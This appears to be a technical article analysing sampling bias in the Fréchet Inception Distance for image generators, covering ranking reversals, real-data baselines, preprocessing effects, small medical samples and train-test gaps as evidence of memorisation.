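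With real features, the incentive to reduce spread is very weak. If c = 32,000, n = 50,000 and the total variance is at least 62, the best reduction in spread is at most about 0.5%, which lowers the expected score by less than 0.002. A generator whose spread was 5% too small would reduce its bias by about 0.03 but increase its true distance by at least 0.16. Narrowing only the directions with little variance could lower the expected score somewhat more than narrowing all of them equally, but sampling bias alone still creates little incentive to reduce variety that the FID can detect.

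### A reliable reversal with 2,048 features

The second example by Bińkowski and colleagues is more troubling because the wrong ranking appears in every trial. They imitated Inception-v3 features by drawing 2,048 normal variables and replacing negative values with zero. Before this replacement, every variable in the reference had mean 1 and variance 1. Generator A's variables had the same variance but a mean of 0. Generator B's variables had the same mean, but they were correlated and their average variance was 3.4.

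| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Population distance | 1,123.0 | 1,114.8 |
| Average estimate with 50,000 samples | 1,133.7 | 1,136.2 |
| Average estimate with 100,000 samples | 1,128.0 | 1,126.4 |

Generator B's true distance from the reference is smaller than A's, but with 50,000 samples, all 100 estimates for A were below all 100 for B. The standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so a user could not have spotted the error from the results. With 100,000 samples, the order was correct in all 100 trials.

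The bias at 50,000 samples was 10.7 for A and 21.4 for B. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves A's features with a variance of 0.34, compared with 0.75 for the reference. The leading-order formula then predicts a bias of 10.6 for A. B's greater spread gave it twice A's bias, and the difference outweighed B's true advantage of 8.2.

This proves that a standard sample of 50,000 can reliably put two generators in the wrong order. It is a weaker guide to everyday comparisons, because both distances exceed 1,100, hundreds of times the scores of current models, and the two generators fail in opposite ways. Two generators need very different feature variances for their biases to differ twofold. If both score below 3, their covariances are close to the reference covariance, so their biases should also be close.

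### How much the bias differs between real generators

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, argued that the bias makes comparisons unreliable even at a fixed sample size. They treat the FID as a smooth function G of averages over generated images. If I is the true average and a sample of N images gives I plus a random error, then expanding G to second order gives an expected score of

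G(I) + K/N

plus smaller terms. The linear part of the error averages to zero, and K is half the second derivative of G multiplied by the variance of the quantity being averaged. That variance depends on the generator, and therefore so does K. In the notation used above, K is the generator's own c.

They tested this by plotting FID against 1/N for several generators. The points fell close to straight lines, as the formula predicts, but the slopes differed greatly. They concluded that nobody should compare generators by their FID at any finite N.

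The straight lines are good evidence for the form of the bias, but the differences in slope are weaker evidence for the conclusion. The generators were trained on different datasets, including celebrity faces, other portraits, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The variance of Inception-v3 features differs between such datasets, so c would differ even between perfect generators. Chong and Forsyth acknowledge that these models are not directly comparable.

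Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They independently trained two GANs with the same architecture, and the two lines crossed, so one model had the better score at some sample sizes and the other at the rest. The order of two real models can therefore depend on N. But the models must have had similar scores for their lines to cross, and we cannot tell from a crossing how large the gap between two models has to be before their order no longer depends on N.

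Chen and colleagues' results for seven generators show more directly how much the bias varies between generators. At 50,000 images, the average error was 0.629 and its standard deviation across generators was 0.027, or about 4% of the average, so the biases of two such generators would typically differ by about 0.04. The real variation may be smaller, because the 0.027 includes errors in the reference values. With 10,000 images, the typical difference rises to about 0.19.

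Ordinary sampling noise is about as large as the difference in bias. Chong and Forsyth evaluated five generators 50 times each, using 50,000 images per evaluation, and the standard deviations of the scores were between 0.04 and 0.06. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the difference in bias.

Chen and colleagues also list the published FID of each generator, so we can check whether correcting the bias would have changed any rankings. The number after each name is the image width in pixels. StyleGAN-XL is a GAN, DDO/EDM2 is a diffusion model, and VAR is an autoregressive model.

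| Generator | Published FID | Bias-corrected FID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, 64 | 1.51 | 1.94 | −0.43 |
| DDO/EDM2-S, 64 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| StyleGAN-XL, 256 | 2.30 | 1.58 | 0.72 |
| VAR-d30, 256 | 1.73 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN-XL, 512 | 2.41 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| DDO/EDM2-L, 512 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| VAR-d36, 512 | 2.63 | 1.96 | 0.67 |

The correction does not change the ranking of generators with the same image size. Six of the seven published scores exceed the corrected ones by 0.57 to 0.72, about what c/n predicts. The published score for the smallest StyleGAN-XL is below its corrected one. Sampling bias only raises scores, so it cannot explain this difference, which probably comes from how the images were generated or processed.

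Even when the bias doesn't change the ranking of models, it distorts the ratios between their scores. At 512 pixels, StyleGAN-XL's published score is twice that of DDO/EDM2-L, but the ratio rises to 2.7 after correction. The bias adds roughly the same amount to every score, so the best models' relative advantage looks smaller than it is.

Chong and Forsyth's rule against all comparisons at a fixed sample size is therefore too strict for good generators trained on the same data. At 50,000 images, differences in bias are unlikely to reverse a gap of several tenths, such as the 0.95 between SiT-XL/2 and REPA-E, but they could easily reverse one of 0.03. Chen and colleagues tested only seven generators, all strong. A weak model, or one whose images vary far too little, could have a noticeably different bias, although its true distance would usually be large enough to reveal the flaw.

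## How far apart two sets of real images score

If two sets of real images differed only because of sampling bias, one bias constant per dataset would predict the FID between any two of its splits. This prediction is accurate to within a few per cent for CIFAR-10, but it accounts for less than half of the measured score for ImageNet.

### Published baselines

Bińkowski and colleagues published baselines for three datasets when they showed that FID is biased. *What FID Hides* (Hao Chen, 2026; separate from the work of Chen and colleagues) compared disjoint samples of real images at several sizes. Other values come from papers about generators. *Enhancing variational generation through self-decomposition* (2022) compared a random mix of CIFAR-10 training images with the test set. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), which introduced VAR, lists the score of the ImageNet validation set as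 a "reference lower bound".

| Images | Sizes of the two sets | Sampling | FID | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 200 and 200 | disjoint | 121.0 | Hao Chen |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 2,000 and 2,000 | disjoint | 24.3 | Hao Chen |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 2,500 and 2,500 | disjoint | 19.5 | Hao Chen |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 25,000 and 25,000 | disjoint | 1.99 | Hao Chen |
| CIFAR-10, training against test | 10,000 and 10,000 | with replacement | about 8.1 | Bińkowski and colleagues |
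| CIFAR-10, training against test | probably 10,000 and 10,000 | random training mix, whole test set | 5.3 | *Enhancing variational generation through self-decomposition* |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 categories | 2,500 and 2,500 | disjoint | 25.9 | Hao Chen |
| LSUN bedrooms, 64 × 64 | 25,000 and 25,000 | with replacement | 2.49 | Bińkowski and colleagues |
| CelebA faces, 160 × 160 | 25,000 and 25,000 | with replacement | 2.25 | Bińkowski and colleagues |
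| ImageNet, validation against training | 50,000 and 1,281,167 | whole sets | 1.68 | Yang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, validation against reference | 50,000 and the reference set | whole validation set | 1.78 | *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* |

Sample size explains most of the range in scores. On CIFAR-10, the score falls from 121.0 to 1.99 as the samples grow from 200 to 25,000 images.

For the bedrooms and the faces, KID was zero to three decimal places, which limits how far the average features of the two sets can differ. KID weights the squared distance between the means by 3/2,048, so a KID below 0.0005 means the squared distance is below about 0.34. KID is less sensitive to differences between the covariances, so these could be larger without being detected.

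The FID between two sets of real images also depends on what the images show. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FID between random halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, differs from the FID between random halves of FFHQ. No fixed score can therefore show that two sets share a source.

### CIFAR-10: sampling bias explains the baseline

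When both sets hold n images from the same source, the expected score is about 2c/n, so c is about n times the score, divided by 2. Hao Chen's scores give a c of 24,300 at 2,000 images, 24,400 at 2,500 and 24,900 at 25,000. A lasting difference between the sets would add the same amount to the score at every sample size. A straight line through the scores at 2,000 and 25,000 images, plotted against 1/n, puts that amount at only about 0.05.

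The 8.1 measured by Bińkowski and colleagues looks inconsistent with this, since a c of 24,900 predicts about 5.0 for two sets of 10,000. But they drew the images with replacement, which adds a second layer of error. The 10,000 test images already differ from their source by chance, and a random draw from them, with some images repeated and others missing, differs from the test set by chance as well. The same is true of the 50,000 training images, so the expected score is

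c × (1/50,000 + 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.00032c

The 1/50,000 term is for the training set, one 1/10,000 term is for the test set, and the other two 1/10,000 terms are for the draws. A score of 8.1 then implies that c is about 25,300, close to Hao Chen's values.

Without resampling, the full training and test sets should score c × (1/50,000 + 1/10,000), which is between 2.9 and 3.0 for these values of c. The often-quoted figure of 3.15 for the full splits would fit this estimate, but confirming it requires a documented measurement that describes the preprocessing.

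One objection to this reading is that Bińkowski and colleagues write in their figure caption that sampling without replacement "gives similar results". With a c of 25,000, sets of 2,000 images should score 28 with replacement and 25 without, which would look similar on a graph, but sets of 10,000 should score 8 and 5, a visible difference. The caption may describe the general shape of the curve rather than its last point. If 8.1 did hold without replacement, c would be 40,500, and Hao Chen's samples of 25,000 should have scored 3.2 instead of 1.99. A real difference of about 3 points between the training and test sets could reconcile the two results, but then the random training mix could hardly have scored 5.3. If that mix held 10,000 images, its score implies a c of at most 26,500.

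The resampling also inflates the scores for bedrooms and faces. Bińkowski and colleagues computed these scores from bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement and are the same size as the original set. If they resampled both sets, the expected score is 4c/25,000, twice the value for the original images. In that case, c is about 15,600 for the bedrooms and 14,100 for the faces, and the original images would have scored about 1.2 and 1.1.

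An experiment with generated faces supports the lower constant. Hao Chen compared two independent sets of 5,000 images from StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN trained on FFHQ. The same generator made both sets, so the population distance was zero, but the FID was 5.97. That implies a c of about 14,900. Faces vary less than the images in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, which probably explains the smaller bias.

### Which features produce the bias

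Another of Hao Chen's experiments tested whether the variance of Inception-v3 features is concentrated in a few directions. Chen took two disjoint sets of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and moved the features of one set 10% closer to their mean. The average FID barely changed, from 19.50 to 19.43.

Shrinking one set by a factor s multiplies the bias in the covariance term by s and adds (1 − s)²T, where T is the total variance. Ignoring the tiny contribution of the means, we get

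19.43 = 0.9 × 19.50 + 0.01T

so T is about 188. The same value predicts scores of 23.1 for s = 0.8 and 23.3 for s = 1.1, and Hao Chen did find those two scores nearly equal.

If all 2,048 directions shared this variance equally, c would be about 96,000. The measured c is 24,400, which would correspond to equal variance across about 510 directions, so the variance must be concentrated in some directions more than others.

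When Hao Chen kept only the 128 directions with the most variance, the baseline at 2,500 images fell from 19.5 to 2.5. About seven-eighths of the baseline therefore depends on the other 1,920 directions, even though each has little variance.

Hao Chen also replaced one of the real samples with draws from a Gaussian fitted to the other, still using 128 directions. The score fell from 2.52 to 1.16. The formula predicts that the score will halve, because the fitted Gaussian has exactly the reference's mean and covariance, so only one set has sampling error. The scores were lower than predicted by about 8% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests that the non-Gaussian shape of real features adds only about a tenth to the bias, at least in these leading directions.

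### Differences that come from processing

Besides sampling bias, a split baseline can reflect real differences between the splits and differences in how they were processed. To measure the effect of processing alone, we can process one set of images in two ways and compare the two versions. Both contain the same photographs, so neither sampling error nor a difference in content can raise the score.

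According to the documentation for clean-fid, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *clean-fid for Evaluating Generative Models* (2021), Parmar and colleagues tested the effect of resizing on FFHQ while developing clean-fid as a standard routine. They resized the faces with the bicubic filter of PIL, a Python image library, and again with the bicubic filters of OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow. The FID between the PIL version and each of the others was at least 6. Between the PIL bicubic version and versions made with other correctly implemented PIL filters, it was 0.75 or less.

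An FID difference of 6 from image processing is twice the expected baseline between the full CIFAR-10 splits. Such a difference can easily arise when a laboratory downloads published statistics for the training set and processes the test images with its own code. Even choosing between two correct filters can change FID as much as sampling bias does in a standard evaluation.

Compression has a smaller effect in the one case with comparable numbers. LSUN's church photographs are JPEGs saved at quality 75. StyleGAN2 scored 3.87 on them with the older resizing code and 4.08 with clean-fid, but 3.48 when Parmar and colleagues compressed the generated images at quality 87. If one split of a dataset is stored as JPEGs and the other as uncompressed images, part of the baseline will come from the file format.

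Scores on the Ecosyste.ms leaderboard also allow a rough check of the sampling formula. With the older code, StyleGAN2's faces scored 2.83 against 50,000 FFHQ images and 2.76 against all 70,000. A c of 14,900 predicts a drop of 0.085, close to the observed 0.07, although the scores vary by about 0.03 between runs. The same leaderboard compares 10,000 images from each CIFAR-10 generator with the 10,000 test images, and the best generator scores 8.20. Two real sets of that size should score about 5, so more than half of the 8.20 is probably sampling bias.

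### Separating the parts by re-splitting

Random re-splitting measures the sampling bias without any assumption about c. For a dataset with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the procedure pools all 60,000, randomly divides them into new sets of 50,000 and 10,000, computes the FID between the two sets, and repeats this many times. Shuffling spreads any real difference between the original splits, and any difference in processing, randomly across both sets, so the average FID measures the sampling bias at those sizes.

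Subtracting the shuffled splits' average score from the original split's score estimates the population distance between the two original sets. Sampling errors have no preferred direction relative to a fixed difference between the sets, so on average the bias adds to the population distance, provided the splits are similar enough to have nearly the same bias. The same reasoning does not justify subtracting a split baseline from a model's score. The shuffled scores also show how much variation to expect by chance. If the original split scores higher than all of 99 random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

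The procedure takes little computation because the network processes each image only once. Shuffling the stored features and recomputing the means and covariances takes far less computation than running the network.

Re-splitting the data cannot distinguish a difference in content from a difference in processing. Doing so requires processing both splits again from the original files with the same code. If the baseline falls, the earlier processing was responsible. Reprocessing cannot undo differences already in the files, such as heavier compression of one split, and whether these count as content or processing is partly a matter of definition.

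The images must also be independent of one another. Medical collections often hold many scans of each patient, and researchers normally keep each patient's scans in one split. If the shuffling ignores this, the same patients appear on both sides and the shuffled sets look too similar. The original split then appears to contain a real difference when the two sets only contain different people. Keeping each patient's scans together during shuffling avoids this problem.

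### ImageNet: more than half remains unexplained

With a c of 32,000, the ImageNet validation set should score

32,000 × (1/50,000 + 1/1,281,167) ≈ 0.67

against the training set. The measured values are 1.68 and 1.78, which leaves 1.0 to 1.1 points, or about 60% of the score, for something other than sampling bias. Raising c to 35,000, the highest value that Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest, increases the prediction only to 0.73.

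The weak point of this argument is that Chen and colleagues measured c on generated images, and real photographs might vary more and so have more bias. But to explain the whole baseline, c for real photographs would have to be between 81,000 and 86,000, about two and a half times the value measured on generated images. Hao Chen's real photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 categories, give a c of 32,300. The non-Gaussian shape of real features seems to add far too little to make up the difference.

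Processing plausibly causes at least part of the excess. If both papers compared the whole validation set with the whole training set, they used the same photographs and had the same sampling errors, so the difference of 0.10 between their scores must come from processing. The resizing experiments on FFHQ show that an effect ten times as large is possible. However, Yang and colleagues scored the validation photographs in the same way as their generators' images, so an obvious mistake is unlikely, and the two splits may differ in content.

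Measuring FID between random re-splits would help explain the excess. If the average is about 0.67, the original splits differ in content or processing, and if it is about 1.7, the estimate of c is badly wrong. KID would help show whether a difference lies in the means or the covariances. An excess of 1.0 entirely in the means would produce a KID of at least 0.0015, which is large enough to measure with 50,000 photographs. A KID near zero would suggest that the difference is in the covariances.

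Until someone has done this, 1.78 is a poor lower bound, because a perfect generator should score well below it and several existing generators already do.

### Very small samples in cell and medical imaging

Researchers using microscopes or medical scanners often have only a few dozen images of each kind. The rule that bias is proportional to 1/n fails for samples this small. For two CIFAR-10 samples of 200 images, it predicts a score of about 250, but Hao Chen measured 121.0. The rule is an approximation for small errors, and the errors at 200 images are too large for it. The score also cannot grow without limit, because the covariance term would average only twice the total variance, or about 376 for CIFAR-10, even if the two sample covariances had no direction in common.

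Real images can score over 100 against other real images. In *MorphGen*, Demirel, Fumero and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on fluorescence microscope images of human cells in which a treatment had silenced one gene. For five treatments, they compared sets of only 16 real images. In *Pano-GAN*, Pedersen, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared 25 dental X-rays with 2,000 others. The table also includes two of Hao Chen's comparisons.

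| Images | Sizes of the two sets | Real against real | Generated against real | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, five treatments | 16 and 16 | 104.3 to 121.7 | 109.3 to 127.5 | Demirel and colleagues |
| Dental X-rays | 25 and 2,000 | 138.4 | 312.8 to 364.5 | Pedersen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 and 200 | 121.0 | 130.8 to 173.6 | Hao Chen |
| ImageNet, 10 categories | 450 and 450 | 70.3 | 88.7 to 101.6 | Hao Chen |

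The similar scores of real and generated cells are weak evidence that the generated images are good, although Demirel and colleagues take them as a sign of quality. The generated images scored on average only 5 points worse than the real ones, and for one treatment they scored better, at 112.6 against 119.6. But Demirel and colleagues estimate that a score based on 16 images can fluctuate by 10 to 15 points, so a noticeably worse generator might have produced similar scores.

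The X-rays show that a small sample can still reveal a gross failure. The generated X-rays scored at least 174 points above the real baseline, while images of pure noise scored 658.2. A dentist who rated the generated X-rays also found that artefacts considerably impaired them.

Demirel and colleagues try to account for the baseline by dividing by it. Their Relative FID is the score between generated and real images divided by the score between two separate sets of real images, so a value of 1 means that generated images score like real ones. This ratio still depends on which crops are used. On small crops of their own images, their generator, MorphGen, scored 205.5 against a baseline of 144.7, a ratio of 1.42. CellFlux, a rival generator, scored 168.8 against a baseline of 80.7 on crops that its developers had prepared differently, a ratio of 2.09. When Demirel and colleagues tested MorphGen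 on CellFlux's crops, its ratio rose to 2.26, slightly worse than CellFlux's.

They reasonably attribute the change to MorphGen having been trained on differently prepared images, but part of it may also come from the ratio itself. If a score is roughly a baseline plus an excess, the ratio is 1 + excess/baseline. Anything that raises the baseline, such as a smaller sample or more varied images, pushes the ratio towards 1 and makes the generator look better. Relative FIDs are therefore comparable only when the real images, their preparation and the sample sizes are the same, and then the ordinary FID gives the same ranking.

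The stated sample size can also be misleading. For treatments with fewer than 500 images, some of which had fewer than 50, Demirel and colleagues padded the real set with flipped and rotated copies. These copies add almost no information about how cells vary. The published ratios imply a real baseline of about 36 for these comparisons, compared with 25 to 29 for comparisons by cell type, which needed no copies. The groups of cells also differ, so the copies may not account for the whole increase.

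Accounting for the baseline reverses the apparent result for the brain scans in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026). Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues built a GAN and a diffusion model that add lesions to healthy scans. Against real scans with lesions, the GAN's images scored 41.69 and the diffusion model's 7.61, but the two set-ups had very different baselines. In the GAN's set-up, two batches of healthy scans scored 27.87 against each other, and healthy scans scored 41.75 against scans with lesions. In the diffusion model's set-up, which enlarged the images from 270 to 512 pixels, healthy scans scored 5.84 against scans with lesions. By this measure, the GAN's lesions brought the healthy scans no closer to real scans with lesions, and the diffusion model's moved them slightly further away. Wilming and colleagues note that the lesions fill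 only a small part of each image, so the unchanged background dominates the score.

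## What copying the training set does to the train-test gap

A generator can have a better FID on the training set than on the test set without overfitting, because the training set is normally larger and so contributes less sampling bias. Since this bias is about c/n + c/m, we can calculate how large the train-test gap should be for a generator that copies everything and for one that copies nothing.

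The calculation does not come from a published paper. It assumes that the bias constant is the same for every pair of sets, that higher-order terms are small, and that the training and test images come from the same distribution.

### Two imaginary generators on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images and m = 10,000 test images. We set c = 26,250, which gives the often-quoted FID of 3.15 between the full splits. Most measurements on real CIFAR-10 images give a slightly lower c, between 24,300 and 25,300.

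The copier returns every training image once, so it scores exactly 0 against the training set. Its FID to the test set is whatever the training set itself would score:

26,250 × (1/50,000 + 1/10,000) = 3.15

The perfect generator draws 50,000 new images. Its expected FID to the training set is

26,250 × (1/50,000 + 1/50,000) = 1.05

and its expected FID to the test set is again 3.15.

| | FID to training set | FID to test set | Train-test gap |
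|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Perfect generator | 1.05 | 3.15 | 2.10 |

The test score does not distinguish the copier from the perfect generator, whatever the value of c, because the training set is itself a sample of 50,000 fresh images from the source, just as the perfect generator's output would be. The training score does distinguish them, but it is better for the copier. The perfect generator still has a train-test gap of 2.10, even though it has not overfitted at all.

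In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) scored CIFAR-10's own training images as if a generator had made them. These images scored 0.51 against the training set and 5.63 against the test set. A GAN scored 38.6 against both, so copying the training set gave a score 33 points better even on held-out images. The copied images' scores are higher than the 0 and 3.15 expected for the complete sets, probably because the comparison used random draws. The 0.51 is about what 50,000 draws with repeats should score against the full training set (0.53), and the 5.63 is close to what 10,000 such draws should score against the test set (5.78). Gulrajani and colleagues mention both sample sizes in different places, so the gap between the copied images' two scores is not a clean test of the formula.

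### Why the two gaps differ by 2c/N

For a single feature with variance L, the squared difference between the mean of n new images and the mean of the N training images is L/n + L/N on average, because the two means have independent errors.

If the n images are instead a random selection from the training set, the two errors are no longer independent. The selection shares part of the training set's error, and the average squared difference falls to L/n − L/N. It reaches zero when the selection is the whole set. To leading order, the errors in the covariances behave in the same way, so the expected scores are:

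| | FID to training set | FID to test set | Train-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | c/n − c/N | c/n + c/m | c/m + c/N |
| Perfect generator | c/n + c/N | c/n + c/m | c/m − c/N |

The gaps differ by 2c/N. This difference does not depend on n or m, so we cannot enlarge it by generating more images or collecting more test images.

The copier's train-test gap is larger than the perfect generator's by 1.05 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.05 on ImageNet, where N = 1,281,167 and c = 32,000. If each generator produces 50,000 ImageNet images and the test set is the 50,000 validation photographs, the copier should score 0.615 against the training set and the perfect generator 0.665. Both should score 1.28 against the validation set. The difference of 0.05 is about as large as the sampling noise in a single score, although part of that noise cancels in a gap because both scores use the same generated images.

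The difference is small because a copier's FID depends only on how far the training set's mean and covariance are from those of the source. With more than a million photographs, they are very close. Gulrajani and colleagues make a more general argument. If a measure needs only m images for an accurate estimate and a model has memorised m² images, a random draw of m memorised images will probably contain few or no repeats. The draw therefore looks like one of fresh images, and the measure cannot penalise the memorisation.

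They propose that a useful model should at least be closer to the true distribution than its training set is. For the FID, this means a population distance below c/N, which is 0.53 on CIFAR-10 and 0.025 on ImageNet. None of the seven ImageNet generators that Chen and colleagues tested meets this standard, and the lowest bias-corrected distance among them is 0.33.

A model can score well by copying only part of the training set. If it has memorised k images and repeats them without limit, its population distance is about c/k, so it needs c/D images to match a generator whose distance is D. For the best of those seven generators, that is roughly 97,000 photographs, or 8% of the training set. Matching a weaker model takes far fewer. On a 32-pixel version of ImageNet, Gulrajani and colleagues found that 1,024 memorised images were enough to beat a well-trained GAN on FID.

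The gap is no better at detecting such a narrow copier than a complete one. The narrow copier's training score is about c/k − c/N and its test score is about c/k + c/m, so k cancels and the gap is again c/m + c/N.

### Copying part of the output

A real model is more likely to copy some of its output than all of it. Suppose a fraction p of its images are copies of random training images and the rest are new. The generator's mean and covariance lie a fraction p of the way from the true values to the training set's values. FID uses squared distances, so the training set's contribution to the training score shrinks from c/N to (1 − p)²c/N, while the test score rises by p²c/N. The train-test gap is therefore 2pc/N larger than the perfect generator's.

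Copying a tenth of the output from the CIFAR-10 training set improves the training score by 0.10 and worsens the test score by only 0.005. *Jumping up and down* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 FIDs of 1.97 for EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, and 2.07 for its own new model, so copying a tenth of the output could produce a lead as large as EDM's. The copying would also be hard to notice, because the same paper's attempt to reproduce EDM scored 2.09, 0.12 worse than the published result.

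### The scores of a real diffusion model

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reports that its CIFAR-10 model, DDPM, had an FID of 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set. The gap is 2.07, so the test score is 65% higher than the training score, which would look like serious overfitting if these were a classifier's error rates.

Even a perfect generator should have a train-test gap of 2.10. Subtracting the perfect generator's expected scores from DDPM's leaves 2.12 on the training set and 2.09 on the test set. DDPM is therefore about the same distance from the true distribution by either measure, so its gap is not evidence of overfitting.

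The gap of 2.07 doesn't rule out copying either. With c between 24,300 and 26,500, the expected gap without copying is between 1.94 and 2.12, and each tenth of the output that is copied adds about 0.1. The observed gap therefore fits a model that copies anything from none to an eighth of its output, or closer to a fifth if we allow for a few hundredths of random variation. Much heavier copying fits poorly, since copying half of the output should have produced a gap of about 2.5. If the assumptions hold, the two scores are evidence against wholesale copying, but they don't help detect the milder overfitting that one would worry about in such a model.

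Scores computed from different numbers of generated images are even easier to misread. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes a DDPM-type model trained on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. Its FID was 5.1 when 50,000 generated images were compared with the training set, and 9.7 when 10,000 were compared with the test set. The paper warns readers not to compare its test scores with published ones. With c = 26,250, we should expect a difference of 4.2 even without copying, half from the smaller test set and half from the smaller number of generated images.

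The actual difference is 4.6, which leaves 0.4 unexplained. Either copying about two-fifths of the output or a bias 8% larger than the rule predicts for sets of 10,000 images would account for that, and we can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right.

### Reference sets of equal size

The perfect generator's gap comes entirely from the unequal sizes of the two reference sets, so it is easy to remove. If a random subset of r training images replaces the full training set, the perfect generator's expected gap becomes c/m − c/r and the copier's becomes c/m − c/r + 2c/N. When r = m, the perfect generator's expected gap is zero and the copier's is 2c/N.

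On CIFAR-10, suppose that the reference is 10,000 random training images. The perfect generator scores 3.15 against them and 3.15 against the test set. The copier no longer scores zero on training images, because it outputs 40,000 images that the subset lacks. It scores

26,250 × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) = 2.10

against the subset and 3.15 against the test set. The gaps are now 0 and 1.05 instead of 2.10 and 3.15.

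Using equal numbers of training and test images makes the gap much easier to interpret, because its expected value without copying no longer depends on c. With unequal numbers, a 5% error in c would shift that value by 0.1, as much as copying a tenth of the output would. Gulrajani and colleagues took the same precaution with a distance based on a neural network trained to tell real images from generated ones. They tracked this distance while training a GAN, using 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images so that set size would not bias the comparison.

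Choosing a subset adds some random error. The CIFAR-10 training set divides into five non-overlapping subsets of 10,000 images, and averaging their five scores removes most of this error with little extra computation.

Equal sizes, however, do not change the signal, which for a model that copies the whole training set is still only 1.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Only training on fewer images would increase it. With 5,000 training images and the same c as CIFAR-10, the signal would be 10.5.

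### How well the assumptions hold

The calculation uses one value of c for every set. This matters less for the gap than it seems, because the generated images contribute the same bias to both scores and it cancels, leaving only the bias from the two sets of real images.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* provides a good check on that part. The experiments set aside 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and scored each saved version of each model against these and against the 10,000 test images. No model trained on either set, so copying could not affect the comparison. The two scores differed by 2.44, with a spread of 0.07 across the saved versions. The rule predicts a difference of c/5,000 − c/10,000, which is 2.63 for c = 26,250 and 2.44 for c = 24,400. The prediction is within about 7% for the higher constant and almost exact for the lower one.

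The offset hardly changed between models, even though they differed greatly in quality, with test scores from 9.7 to nearly 40 among the versions selected for reporting. A generator's own faults therefore seem to have little effect on the bias from the reference sets, at least for models of this one type.

Higher-order terms are harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues show that for Gaussian features the bias is a series with terms proportional to 1/n, 1/n², and so on. If the 1/n² term explains all of the drift in their ImageNet measurements, it makes up about 15% of the bias at 10,000 images and 3.5% at 50,000. An extra 15% of bias on a test set of 10,000 images would raise the perfect generator's gap on CIFAR-10 by about 0.4. But there is no such drift for the real CIFAR-10 images, where the estimates of c from samples of 2,000 and 25,000 images differ by less than 3% and the smaller samples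 give the lower value.

This problem affects the difference between the copier's gap and the perfect generator's gap less than it affects either gap alone. When both output N images, their expected test scores are exactly equal, and the copier's training score is zero. The difference between their gaps is therefore the expected FID between two independent sets of N real images. Hao Chen measured an FID of 1.99 between two sets of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, so two sets of 50,000 should score about 1.0, which agrees well with 1.05.

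The assumption of a shared distribution is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but doubtful for ImageNet, where sampling bias explains less than half of the baseline of 1.68. A generator that returned the whole training set would have a gap of 1.68, while a perfect generator that drew equally many new images from the training set's source would have a gap of about 1.63. To tell them apart, we would need to know the expected gap to within 0.05, but the two published measurements of the baseline differ by 0.1.

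The problem is worse for a real generator, because its own errors may happen to point towards the validation set or away from it. Since FID is a squared distance, this changes the train-test gap. If the true FID is 1.0 between the two splits and 0.64 between the generator and the training set's source, the triangle inequality allows the gap to shift by up to 2√(1.0 × 0.64) = 1.6 in either direction. A shift that large would require perfect alignment, which is very unlikely in 2,048 dimensions, but a thirtieth of it would be enough to hide or imitate complete copying.

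Pooling the photographs and choosing a new test set at random would remove the difference between the splits. It would also require retraining the model, because the existing one has already seen most of the pool.

### Matching the training set without copying it

The formulas involve only means and covariances, so any generator whose mean and covariance match the training set's has the same train-test gap as a model that copies the training set, whatever its images look like. Even a gap clearly larger than the perfect generator's therefore would not prove that a model copies images.

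The simplest example is a generator that computes the mean and covariance of N real samples and draws new samples from the Gaussian with those values. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* studies this generator as a model of learning from data. When all the data are real, the average squared error of its mean is the total variance divided by N, the same as for the training set's mean. The generator never repeats a training sample, but its mean and covariance have the same errors as the training set's, so its expected gap is c/m + c/N.

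Like Gaussian fits, image generators learn about the source only through the training set, so we should expect them to inherit some of its sampling errors. The perfect generator, which has the true mean and covariance, is a convenient benchmark, but no trained model is guaranteed to reach it. A model whose gap is 0.3 above the benchmark may have copied images, or it may have matched the average colour and texture of its training images slightly too closely.

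In one example, Hao Chen took the features of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and constructed an artificial sample that had the same mean and covariance but fell into two clusters. Its FID to the original set was 0.003, while a second set of 2,500 real images scored 19.5 against the original. Because the artificial sample has the original set's statistics, it must also score about 19.5 against the second set. Its train-test gap is therefore about 19.5, the full value of 2c/N for 2,500 images, even though its feature vectors are invented.

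Chen then ran a similar experiment on pixels, using an optimiser to adjust 512 small images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception-v3 features approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise to a human viewer, but by FID they were much closer to the photographs than other real photographs were, at 24.7 compared with 58.6. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding scores were 31.1 and 76.0. A search for near-duplicates would have flagged hardly any of these optimised images.

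No ordinary training method would produce such images, because the optimiser worked directly on the score and used the same reference set as the final evaluation. The score is also very heavily biased for samples of 512 images, so this kind of gain can be large. With the full ImageNet training set as the reference, a generator that matched the training statistics instead of the true ones would improve its expected score by only c/N, or 0.025.

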